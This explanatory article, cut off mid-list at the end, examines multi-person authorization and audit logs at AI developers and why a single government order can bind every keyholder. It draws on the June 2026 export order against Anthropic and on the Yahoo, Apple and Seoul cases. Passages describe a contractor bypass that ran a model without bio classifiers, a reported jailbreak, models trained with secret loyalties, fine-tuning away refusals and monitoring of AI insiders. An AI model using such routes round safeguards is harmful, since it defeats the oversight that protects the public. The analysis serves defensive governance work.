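# Corporate internal controls at AI developers when a government can override them

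## What are multi-person authorization and audit logs for?

Multi-person authorization requires a set number of people, for example three of five, to approve a sensitive action. An audit log records who requested, approved and carried out an action, and when. Companies that develop advanced AI use the two together, chiefly to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model where the company that trained it can't monitor its use.

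Multi-person authorization and audit logs are meant to guard against thieves and dishonest staff. But a government can issue a binding order to the company, and through it to every approver at once, so a rule that three of five people must agree stops very little. Whether the controls are still useful then depends on what they do besides blocking actions.

### One request, followed through

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants to copy the weights of an unreleased model to another computing cluster for a test. If the company has neither multi-person authorization nor audit logs, she can use her standing permission to copy them without anyone else ever knowing.

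Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a stricter sequence, used as part of the security for its model Claude Opus 4. The engineer first authenticates with a physical security key, a small device that a thief with only her password would lack, and then gives a justification. A second person must authorize the request at the time she makes it. Any permission she gets expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic calls this two-party control. It is the smallest form of multi-person authorization, and the second person is a keyholder, meaning someone whose approval or credential counts towards the required number.

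A full audit log of the same episode would record her name, her reason, the approver's name, the times, what she copied, and where she copied it to. Software analyzes the log first. Anthropic describes automated analysis of centrally stored security logs, with alerts for suspicious activity, and in 2024 it planned to have security analysts work through the incidents. The approval rule makes this analysis easier because, if every legitimate access to the weights is brief and follows a request, an access without one stands out.

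Requiring several approvers makes theft less likely if they decide independently. For example, if five keyholders each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being willing to help a thief, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least three would help is about one in 100,000. This calculation no longer applies when an order reaches all five together. Even an ordinary thief can improve his chances under two-party control if he gets to choose his approver and picks a friend, or someone too busy to read the request.

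A different engineer might want to run a model without its usual refusals, perhaps to measure how much it could help a malicious user. She never handles the weights as a file, so a rule about copying them does not apply to her. The interface employees use to run the model has to require approval for this, and the log has to record her prompts and the model's responses. This is the harder of the two requests to police, because staff at an AI company use internal models all day for ordinary work.

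### What developers say they have

The public case for two-party control goes back at least to July 2023, when Anthropic's post *Frontier Model Security* called such control necessary for securing advanced AI systems. In October 2024, Anthropic set out a plan, which it described as non-binding, to use multi-party authorization to end standing, high-privilege access to weights and to store the major security logs in one place. Anthropic (2026) keeps that plan on the page where it tracks changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. By May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had implemented two-party control for access to weights and that its monitoring included central logging of security events. It also listed "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the things it still had to reduce.

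Anthropic plans to log much more than security events. The Frontier Safety Roadmap that its scaling policy calls for includes a goal nicknamed "eyes on everything", with a target date of January 1, 2027. The company wants comprehensive, centralized records of all its critical AI development activities, and it wants AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". If it succeeds, an investigator could reconstruct how somebody trained or altered a model as well as who opened the file. This describes the roadmap's goals as of May 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version of the scaling policy in force from July 8, still has a section on the roadmap.

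Controls on the internal use of models are only partly in place. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of August 31, 2026, that it had extended offline monitoring, meaning review after the event, to most of its internal use of frontier models as agents. It was still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Controls against accidents may do little to stop an engineer or executive who runs such agents deliberately.

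Two recent lapses at Anthropic suggest how far practice can drift from policy. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that a safety filter had been missing for eleven months without the company noticing, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for using models through software, and used models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was running without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which closed it the same day. Nobody took any weights, so the episode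 is no evidence against two-party control. It does show that a company can protect its weights well and still lose track of who is running the model.

OpenAI says less. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the access controls on its unreleased weights, along with encryption and continuous monitoring. The one-line entry does not specify how many people must approve, who they are, or who could change the rule. For employees who use a model through an interface, as the engineer who wants no refusals does, OpenAI limits access to authorized personnel, regularly reviews the access controls, and monitors and rate-limits access. It does not mention multi-party approval for this kind of access, and it says only that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access.

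Approving access to weights is also separate from approving a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair. A board committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them. The group only advises, whereas multi-person authorization in the strict sense requires approvers whose refusal blocks the action. A company can require such authorization for access to weights while one person still decides what it releases.

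Outsiders can only partly check these descriptions, which the companies wrote themselves and deliberately left incomplete. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap, partly to avoid informing attackers, and gives the full text to its full-time staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both companies cite external audits and security certifications, and Anthropic says that auditors of its early ASL-3 design found important things to improve. California's SB 53 also requires frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's framework covers the protection of model weights. OpenAI likewise presents its governance framework as a response to specific regulatory duties, including the European Union's Code of Practice. A company that misdescribes its controls in such a document could face legal consequences, but a single line about "multi-party approval" is too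 vague to be easily false.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also only two companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including Google DeepMind, whose policy is version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. A published policy does not by itself show that a developer has multi-person authorization or audit logs, and Anthropic's two-party rule is not evidence about the other developers' controls.

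### Whom the controls are meant to stop

Anthropic says two-party control makes it less likely that one compromised account exposes the weights. This reasoning applies to both a thief with a stolen password and an employee who has turned against the company. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, adopted with Claude Opus 4, is meant to protect against criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups.

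The standard's exclusions matter more here. Anthropic excludes state programs that target it specifically and "state-compromised" insiders, a term that suggests employees working for a government or under its pressure. It also excludes sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have persistent access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The engineer in the example can request temporary access, so she fits this definition. Two-party control plainly hinders her, but Anthropic did not claim under this standard to be secure against her.

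Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A revised footnote that month excluded both wider groups. Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected testing to confirm that a model at this level would not add meaningfully to the harm they could do. It also said it would keep strengthening its protections against insiders. The argument about harm is reasonable for the theft of one particular model, but it gets weaker as models improve, and the company now writes that it may one day be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers.

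All of this concerns states that break in or employ spies. Anthropic's list of attack routes includes coercing employees to assist, which it classes with office break-ins as a physical attack, but it does not include a legal order served on the company. The omission makes sense in a document about theft, since a company that complies with a valid order has not suffered a break-in. However, the ASL-3 report should not be read as a claim about what happens when a government uses its legal authority.

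### Controls that bind the boss

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, examines how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power, and its central concern is senior executives. It notes that a chief executive may already have the permissions an outside thief would need to steal, or may demand them. It therefore recommends security that holds against even the most senior insiders.

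Access to a model without guardrails is dangerous because the model would help with anything. Forethought suggests that staff reach such models only through interfaces that log and monitor their use, or only with permission from several people. More simply, a company could avoid training them. But technical staff routinely fine-tune models, or train them further, in their research, and any round of fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules. Forethought acknowledges that defending against this needs more research.

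The other danger is a secret loyalty, where somebody trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. Forethought recommends separation of duties, so that no single team controls every stage of development. Several people should review all the code used to make a model. Strong access controls should keep anyone from tampering with the process or the weights. Immediately after training, the company should take a digital fingerprint of the weights and store it in several safe places.

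The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different string in practice, so anyone with the stored fingerprint can recompute the hash later and compare the two. A match means that nobody has altered the model since the fingerprint was taken. It does not rule out tampering during training, or theft, because a stolen copy is identical to the original. If the strings differ, an investigator needs the log to find out who changed the model.

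Forethought also recommends that reviewers look for patterns across the logs, knowing each user's role and duties, because some misuse is visible only across many sessions. It wants a designated red team, whose job is to attack the company's own defences, to try to get access to a guardrail-free model under realistic conditions. Forethought accepts that many of the measures could slow work down or create legal risk, and argues that the less burdensome they are, the more likely a company is to keep them when it is under pressure. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but still thinks they are worth having.

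### Five things a control can do

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* divides the company's more than 100 security controls into preventive controls and detection mechanisms. Those two categories are enough for theft, but a government demand requires more categories.

- To prevent an action is to make sure that it does not happen. The approver refuses, and the weights stay where they are.
- To detect it is to let somebody who could respond find out, preferably while a response still matters.
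- To delay it is to lengthen the time between the demand and the result. Anthropic's limits on outbound data do this: the weights of a model are very large, so a slow connection turns a quick theft into a long one.
- To preserve evidence is to keep a record that a court, a legislature or a journalist could use afterwards. The record has to outlast the people who would like it gone, which is why some engineers favour a tamper-evident log, one built so that later deletion or alteration of an entry can be detected.
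- To change the form of a demand is to make the person who wants something ask for it differently. An official may begin with an informal request: a call, a meeting, an unsigned message. If the keyholders may approve nothing without a document, the official has to drop the matter or turn to formal legal process, a written demand that names its legal authority and the responsible official, and that a court could review.

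Against a lone thief, the controls serve mainly to prevent the theft, and their other four functions matter if prevention fails. A binding order on the whole company removes prevention. It also makes detection inside the company much less useful, since the people who would raise the alarm are the ones who received the order. That leaves delay, evidence and the form of the demand. The controls' residual value is what these three achieve once the controls can no longer stop the action.

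The size of that value depends on how determined the government is, meaning how far it will accept the legal, political and practical consequences of getting what it demands. One government might drop a demand after an official phones the company's lawyer and learns that the keyholders need it in writing. Another might obtain an order and litigate for a month. The most determined would send armed officers to the data centre and accept the publicity. A government may also be more determined about some demands than others. It might go to court for a copy of the weights but be unwilling to put its name to a request for a model without refusals. Its officials may not know how far they are willing to go until someone asks them to sign the demand.

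## How can one government order bind every keyholder at once?

A company acts only through people, so an order addressed to the company binds everyone needed to carry it out, including those whose approval the company's own rules require.

### From the company to the keyholder

In the United States, a single injunction, which is a court's command to do something or to stop doing it, can bind many people at once. Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an injunction binds the following people once they have actual notice of it: the parties to the case; the parties' officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys; and anyone else in active concert with them.

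If a court orders an AI developer to hand over a file, the order binds the engineer who holds the second approval as soon as she learns of it, even if the judge does not know she exists. The judges in *Le Tourneau Co. of Georgia v. National Labor Relations Board*, a 1945 federal appeals case, wrote that such people are "bound whether named or not". They added that a court cannot extend an injunction to an outsider whom the law does not otherwise reach just by naming him in it. That limit does not protect a keyholder on the company's payroll. It might protect an independent foundation abroad, although a court could still order the company to change the rule that gives the foundation a vote.

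Courts enforce injunctions by holding people in contempt, which can mean fines or jail. In *Order and Judgment* (2019), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a contempt order in a child labour case. The original 2007 injunction named Paragon Contractors and two men, and used the wording of Rule 65 to cover their employees and associates. Paragon and one of the men appealed against the contempt order and lost, as did Par 2 Contractors, a second company that the injunction had not named.

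Government departments can also issue orders without going to court. Rule 65 does not govern these orders. The duty to obey them comes from a statute, and the penalties can fall on individuals as well as on the company. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison for a person who wilfully violates it. The Defense Production Act allows up to one year. It also protects people from liability for acts that result from complying with an order under the statute, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A keyholder who receives such an order therefore has legal immunity if she approves but risks prosecution for refusing.

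A keyholder could refuse or resign, but the company would still have to comply with the order, and it could give her credential to a colleague. It could also lower the threshold from three approvals to one, because the approval rule is its own policy and is no defence against a valid order.

### Why more keyholders do not help

Some invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose an official telephones five keyholders with an improper request, and three of them must approve. Each gives in with probability 0.1, and each decides without regard to the others. There are ten ways to pick three people out of five, so the sum runs as follows (all figures illustrative):

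- exactly three give in: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- exactly four give in: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five give in: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total probability is about 0.009, so the official fails more than 99 times in 100. With a single approver, the official would succeed 10 times in 100.

Suppose the official sends the company an order instead, and the order has a 0.95 probability of making all five comply at once. In the other 5 percent of cases, it binds none of them and they decide separately, as before. The official then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.009, or roughly 0.95. The company might respond by adding keyholders and raising the threshold.

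| Approval rule (illustrative) | Keyholders decide separately | One order reaches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.1 | 0.955 |
| Three of five | 0.0086 | 0.9504 |
| Five of seven | 0.00018 | 0.9500 |

Requiring five of seven keyholders instead of three of five makes the telephone calls almost fifty times less likely to work, but it changes the order's chance of working by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

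Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, which is when a single event makes several safeguards fail at once. A hospital with three backup generators is well protected against a breakdown in any one of them, but if all three are in the same basement, one flood can stop them all.

Even if keyholders under an order decide independently, and each complies with probability 0.8, at least three of the five will comply with probability 0.94. This is nearly the same result as when the order binds all five. A three-of-five rule amplifies whatever most keyholders are inclined to do, so it almost eliminates conduct that each would probably refuse and makes conduct that each would probably accept close to certain.

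Requiring unanimity works better here because a single refusal blocks the action. If each of five keyholders has a 0.8 probability of complying, all five comply only about a third of the time. But one sick keyholder could then stop legitimate work on any day, and the company could still replace anyone who refused. Adding keyholders helps most when the same order cannot bind the new ones, for instance because they live in another country and work for a different employer.

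A government can have much the same effect without a legal order. For example, a minister might threaten the company's business, and the chief executive might then tell all five keyholders to approve.

### The main legal instruments

Several kinds of order could reach an AI developer, and they differ in what they can demand.

The US Commerce Department can forbid a company to make particular exports without a licence by privately sending it what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, and it does not publish them. It can also issue them quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July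 2026 that the letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

The Defense Production Act, by contrast, can require a company to supply something. It is the instrument closest to an order to hand over or run a model, and the next part of this section covers it.

Surveillance directives concern communications. Under the version of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that Congress passed in 2024, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence can direct a communications provider to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. The provider can challenge the directive in a special court. A company that runs a chatbot could plausibly count as a provider, but the directive would cover what users typed and probably not the model's weights.

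The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their other decisions effective. The FBI relied on it in 2015 and 2016 when it asked courts to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that courts were sceptical because the All Writs Act fills procedural gaps and gives no substantive power to compel production. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant the authority.

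In Britain, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, with the approval of a judicial commissioner. The notice requires the operator to build and maintain the means to carry out later warrants, which can include removing encryption that the operator itself applied. It is uncertain whether an AI developer counts as an operator. If it did, a notice could do lasting damage to an approval rule, because once the company has built a standing route to its data, fewer people may be needed to carry out later demands.

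An order may require secrecy. British law, for example, forbids an operator to disclose a technical capability notice without permission. The keyholders may then know why they are approving an action while most of their colleagues and the public do not.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

In February 2026, during a dispute over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the next day that whether the government could use the Act this way depends on what exactly it demands.

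The act dates from the Korean War, and its main power to compel has two parts. The first, which the government uses routinely, lets the president put government orders ahead of everyone else's. The second lets him require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. The government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, although it drew on these broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

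The easiest demand to defend is priority access, which gives the government the same product as other customers, but first. Rozenshtein regards this authority as well established, and agencies already use it for software. For a model, it would mean a customer account with priority over others. Such an account needs no new copy of the weights, so a rule about access to weights would not apply.

The case is harder when the government wants the existing model without the contractual restrictions, such as Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government would argue that the product, including its weights, is the same and only the contract differs. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers no one an unrestricted version. The regulations let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms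 of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein considers the question open, and thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

Forced retraining would be the most extreme of these demands, since the company would have to train the refusals out of the model. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, finds no clear statement in the act that a company must make something it does not ordinarily supply. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have read the act more broadly. The government could also point out that the act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology.

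Two further arguments favour the company on retraining. First, under the major questions doctrine, American courts have become sceptical when the executive claims vast power from an ambiguous statute. Second, if a company's training choices are a form of expression, an order to remove a model's limits could compel the company to express values it rejects, which the First Amendment may forbid. No court has settled whether training is expression.

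Rozenshtein does not discuss a demand for a copy of the weights. Under his test, the company has a decent argument because it sells access to the model, not copies of it, and the regulations let companies reject orders for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government would reply that the weights already exist, so nobody has to build anything.

A demand for a copy of the model's weights is the worst case for an approval rule, because copying takes only a few approvals and a file transfer, and the government does not need the developer's staff again afterward. Retraining takes sustained work by skilled staff, who can object or do it badly. A demand for retraining also has the weakest legal footing of the three Rozenshtein describes.

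Legal uncertainty gives keyholders little protection, because the act carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects a company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. Keyholders might therefore give their approvals before a judge had reviewed the order. The government may not need to issue an order at all. In Rozenshtein's view, Hegseth did not have to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

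Congress has to renew the act regularly. Most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless extended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A lapse might be short. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the later one in October and November 2025.

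### The Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is the best evidence of how far one order can reach inside an AI developer. Anthropic had released a new model in two versions on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it for defence.

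Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around some of its safeguards. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The next day, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to a source familiar with the company, Anthropic got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Other officials said they had spent hours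 asking the company to work with them. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a different matter, a foreign customer that it linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the jailbreak issue.

These accounts could mostly be true together, since a 90-minute deadline can fall in the middle of several hours of calls. The 90-minute figure depends on unnamed sources, because the administration seems to have made the demand by telephone. In any case, the models were still online when the letter came.

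Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had addressed it to Amodei. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export or transfer of either model to any destination in the world, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, the Miami Herald reported. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

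A government order can affect more people than it covers when the company has no means of obeying it precisely. This order covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore took both models offline for everyone, including American customers, by 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

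The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, including those working in the United States. Any who were keyholders for these models presumably could no longer do that job lawfully. An order can therefore remove keyholders as well as direct them, and a company that lost too many would have to appoint replacements under pressure.

Anthropic complied but objected publicly, arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. Lawyers also doubted that the order was valid. The order relied on two provisions, one allowing interim controls on emerging technologies and the other aimed at military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself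 as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given it power over remote access. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

The challenges came too late to affect the shutdown. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask whether the department had followed the required interagency and public notice process, and whether it had first asked the developer to act voluntarily (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. By then, the models had been offline for days. This supports the assumption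 behind the arithmetic above, that a company will usually obey an order first and test its legality later, but one case is not enough to show whether 0.95 is the right number.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

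Anthropic had made concessions by then. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company also promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), who reported on the letter for Reuters. The threat therefore remained after the order ended, and it extended to other companies. In the July hearing, Kessler said AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for new releases.

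The June order told Anthropic to withhold access, so it is not evidence that a government can make a company run a model or hand one over. An approval rule exists to prevent actions, so it doesn't obstruct an order to stop, which a keyholder can obey by approving nothing. Anthropic also said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is fair and transparent. Its staff lost access to a product and its customers were angry, but nobody had to do something they might have thought dangerous. Keyholders might well resist more if a government ordered them to release the weights or to run a model without refusals.

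### When the government needs no keyholder

A government can also bypass the keyholders, most directly by seizing the machines that store the weights. The Defense Production Act once authorized the US government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. To seize a model outright, the US government would need another legal basis, such as a search warrant in a criminal investigation, or would have to act first and defend the seizure afterwards.

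Encryption gives some protection, because officers who seize disks of encrypted weights still need the decryption keys from the people or systems that hold them. Servers that are running the model are less well protected, because ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights to use them. The government could also serve its order on a cloud provider. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so the weights are presumably held in data centres those companies own. Such an order would bind the provider's employees, and Anthropic's approvers might never hear of it. Its effect would depend largely on whether the provider could access the weights without Anthropic's keys.

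The government might also already have a copy of the model. Early access for testing, of the kind Anthropic promised in June, does not require one, since evaluators can use a model that stays on the company's servers. But a government that runs a model on its own classified network may hold the weights, or at least control the machines that store them. The keyholders gave their approval when the company delivered the model. Officials can later use it for something the company never agreed to without asking anyone at the company, and the company's log will not record it. The company would have to rely on its contract and whatever records the government chose to keep.

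## How much delay do internal controls add, and what is it worth?

When officials do need the keyholders, they have to wait for them, though usually not for long. The company will probably obey the order eventually, so the delay is useful only if someone outside the company, most likely a judge, can intervene before the company complies.

### Where the delay comes from

Three steps can delay compliance with a government demand. Assembling enough approvers takes minutes to hours. Checking that the demand is authentic, and that the official behind it has the authority to make it, takes hours to days. Asking a court for a stay, which suspends the demand while judges consider it, can add days to months. These ranges are rough estimates.

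Stricter approval rules add little to the first step. Suppose, for illustration, that each keyholder takes an hour on average to see and answer a request, and that each answers at a random time, independently of the others. With five keyholders, the first reply arrives after 12 minutes on average, the second 15 minutes later, and the third 20 minutes after that, so a three-of-five rule takes about 47 minutes. A five-of-seven rule takes about 66 minutes, and unanimity among five takes about two hours and 17 minutes. A company could also write a fixed waiting period into its rules, say three days, but an order that demands immediate compliance would override that too.

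Checking a government's written demand can take longer. The letter might be forged, so staff call the department on a number they looked up themselves and confirm that the signatory holds the office. A lawyer checks whether the statute covers the demand. If the letter arrives on a Friday evening, these checks could run into Monday. A determined government can shorten the wait by sending a known official in person with the signed original, which leaves little to verify.

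A willing company can skip both steps. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Cooperation or Resistance?*, drawing on Rozenshtein's earlier work, describes how much discretion technology companies have when a government asks for users' data. They can read each request critically, slow it down by insisting on procedure, or encrypt the data so they have less to hand over. AT&T instead helped readily after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Leaked National Security Agency (NSA) documents show the company helping within days of the start of a surveillance programme that October, and the programme ran without a clear legal basis until 2008. Requiring three of five AT&T managers to agree might have delayed the NSA by only an afternoon.

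Only a court can add weeks or months of delay. A company's internal approvals and checks do not themselves start a court case, but they give its lawyers time to write an application and find a judge to hear it.

### Yahoo and Apple

Yahoo held off the US government for months in 2007 and 2008 by litigating. The Protect America Act, the forerunner of Section 702, became law on August 5, 2007, and let the government issue similar directives to communications companies. Yahoo received some and refused to comply. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found the directives lawful on April 25, 2008. The Act was less than nine months old, so Yahoo had held out for less time than that. Yahoo appealed and asked for a stay, but the court refused the stay, and Yahoo began to comply under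 threat of civil contempt. It lost the appeal on August 22.

The delay was that long partly because it was the government that had to go to court. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc* records that the case began with the government's motion to compel compliance. Yahoo could wait to comply until the court ruled. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 took effect at once and threatened criminal penalties, so to get a delay, Anthropic itself would have had to sue and persuade a judge within hours.

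The government could also make waiting expensive. In a May 2008 document described in ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*, the government threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 for each day of refusal, with the fine doubling every week. At that rate, four weeks would have cost Yahoo about $26 million, and ten weeks about $1.8 billion. Few companies could pay such fines for long, even if their keyholders wanted to keep refusing.

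The Intercept (2014), citing the Washington Post, reports that the government used its victory over Yahoo to press other companies to comply. Nearly all of this happened in secret, and Yahoo's name became public only in 2013. The delay gave judges months to consider the directives, but it didn't help journalists or voters, who didn't know there was a case.

Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016 was public from the start. At the FBI's request, a court had ordered Apple to write software to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, and Apple refused. The standoff lasted about six weeks, from February to late March. It ended when the FBI bought a tool from a third party and dropped the case before a court could rule, according to the National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026).

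Apple never had to write the software the FBI wanted, and the FBI no longer needed it. While a delay gives judges time to think, officials can use it to look for another way in. Against an AI developer, they might try its cloud provider or a copy of the model that already runs on a government network. Apple also had the advantage that the software did not exist yet. An AI developer's model weights already exist, and somebody can copy them in far less than six weeks.

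### Seoul, December 2024

The best evidence that delays of an hour or less can matter comes from South Korea. At about 10:27 pm on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on television and sent troops to the National Assembly. The Assembly had the constitutional power to demand that he lift martial law, but enough lawmakers had to reach the chamber and vote before the soldiers could stop them.

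Colonel Kim Moon-sang was in much the same position as a keyholder. The soldiers' helicopters needed his clearance to cross Seoul, according to Won's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025). He refused it three times, including at 10:46 pm, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 11:40, and at 1:02 am lawmakers voted to demand an end to martial law. Won puts the delay from the refusals at 40 minutes, and The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) puts it at more than 40.

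The helicopters' radio traffic suggests a shorter hold. *On the day martial law was declared* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports from a full transcript that the crews waited outside Seoul's airspace for about 12 minutes, from 10:59 to 11:11. Clearance came 25 minutes after the colonel's first refusal. The rest of the delay may have had other causes. Asia Business Daily quotes a claim that one unit had neglected to prepare because it expected somebody to cancel the deployment, and that two airborne units arrived 48 minutes late as a result.

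Even a 12-minute delay may have mattered. The helicopters went back for more soldiers and landed again at 1:14 am, 12 minutes after the vote. If the operation had run 12 minutes earlier, this second group would have landed during the vote. The soldiers would still have had to get through a crowd and into the building, so the vote might have passed anyway.

Other people also slowed things down. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out, but he told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. Soldiers sent to secure the election commission's servers ate instant noodles at a convenience store while parliament voted, according to The Korea Times (2024). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* gives much of the credit to citizens who blocked armoured vehicles with their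 bodies. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it found that the quick vote was possible only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police", according to the unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025).

An AI developer would rarely have such favorable conditions. Yoon had announced his order on television, and a body with the power to reverse it could meet and vote in under three hours. The delay also depended on who held the post. The clearance procedure let Colonel Kim ask a reasonable question and wait for the answer, but a different colonel could have cleared the helicopters immediately. An approval rule likewise gives a reluctant approver a way to delay but does nothing to slow a willing one.

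### Texas, March 2025

Three months later, opponents of a US deportation operation lost a similar race by about an hour. President Trump had apparently signed a proclamation on March 14, 2025, that used the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. Judge James Boasberg later set out the events of the next day, a Saturday, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025):

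- 1:12 am: five Venezuelans held in Texas sue to stop their removal.
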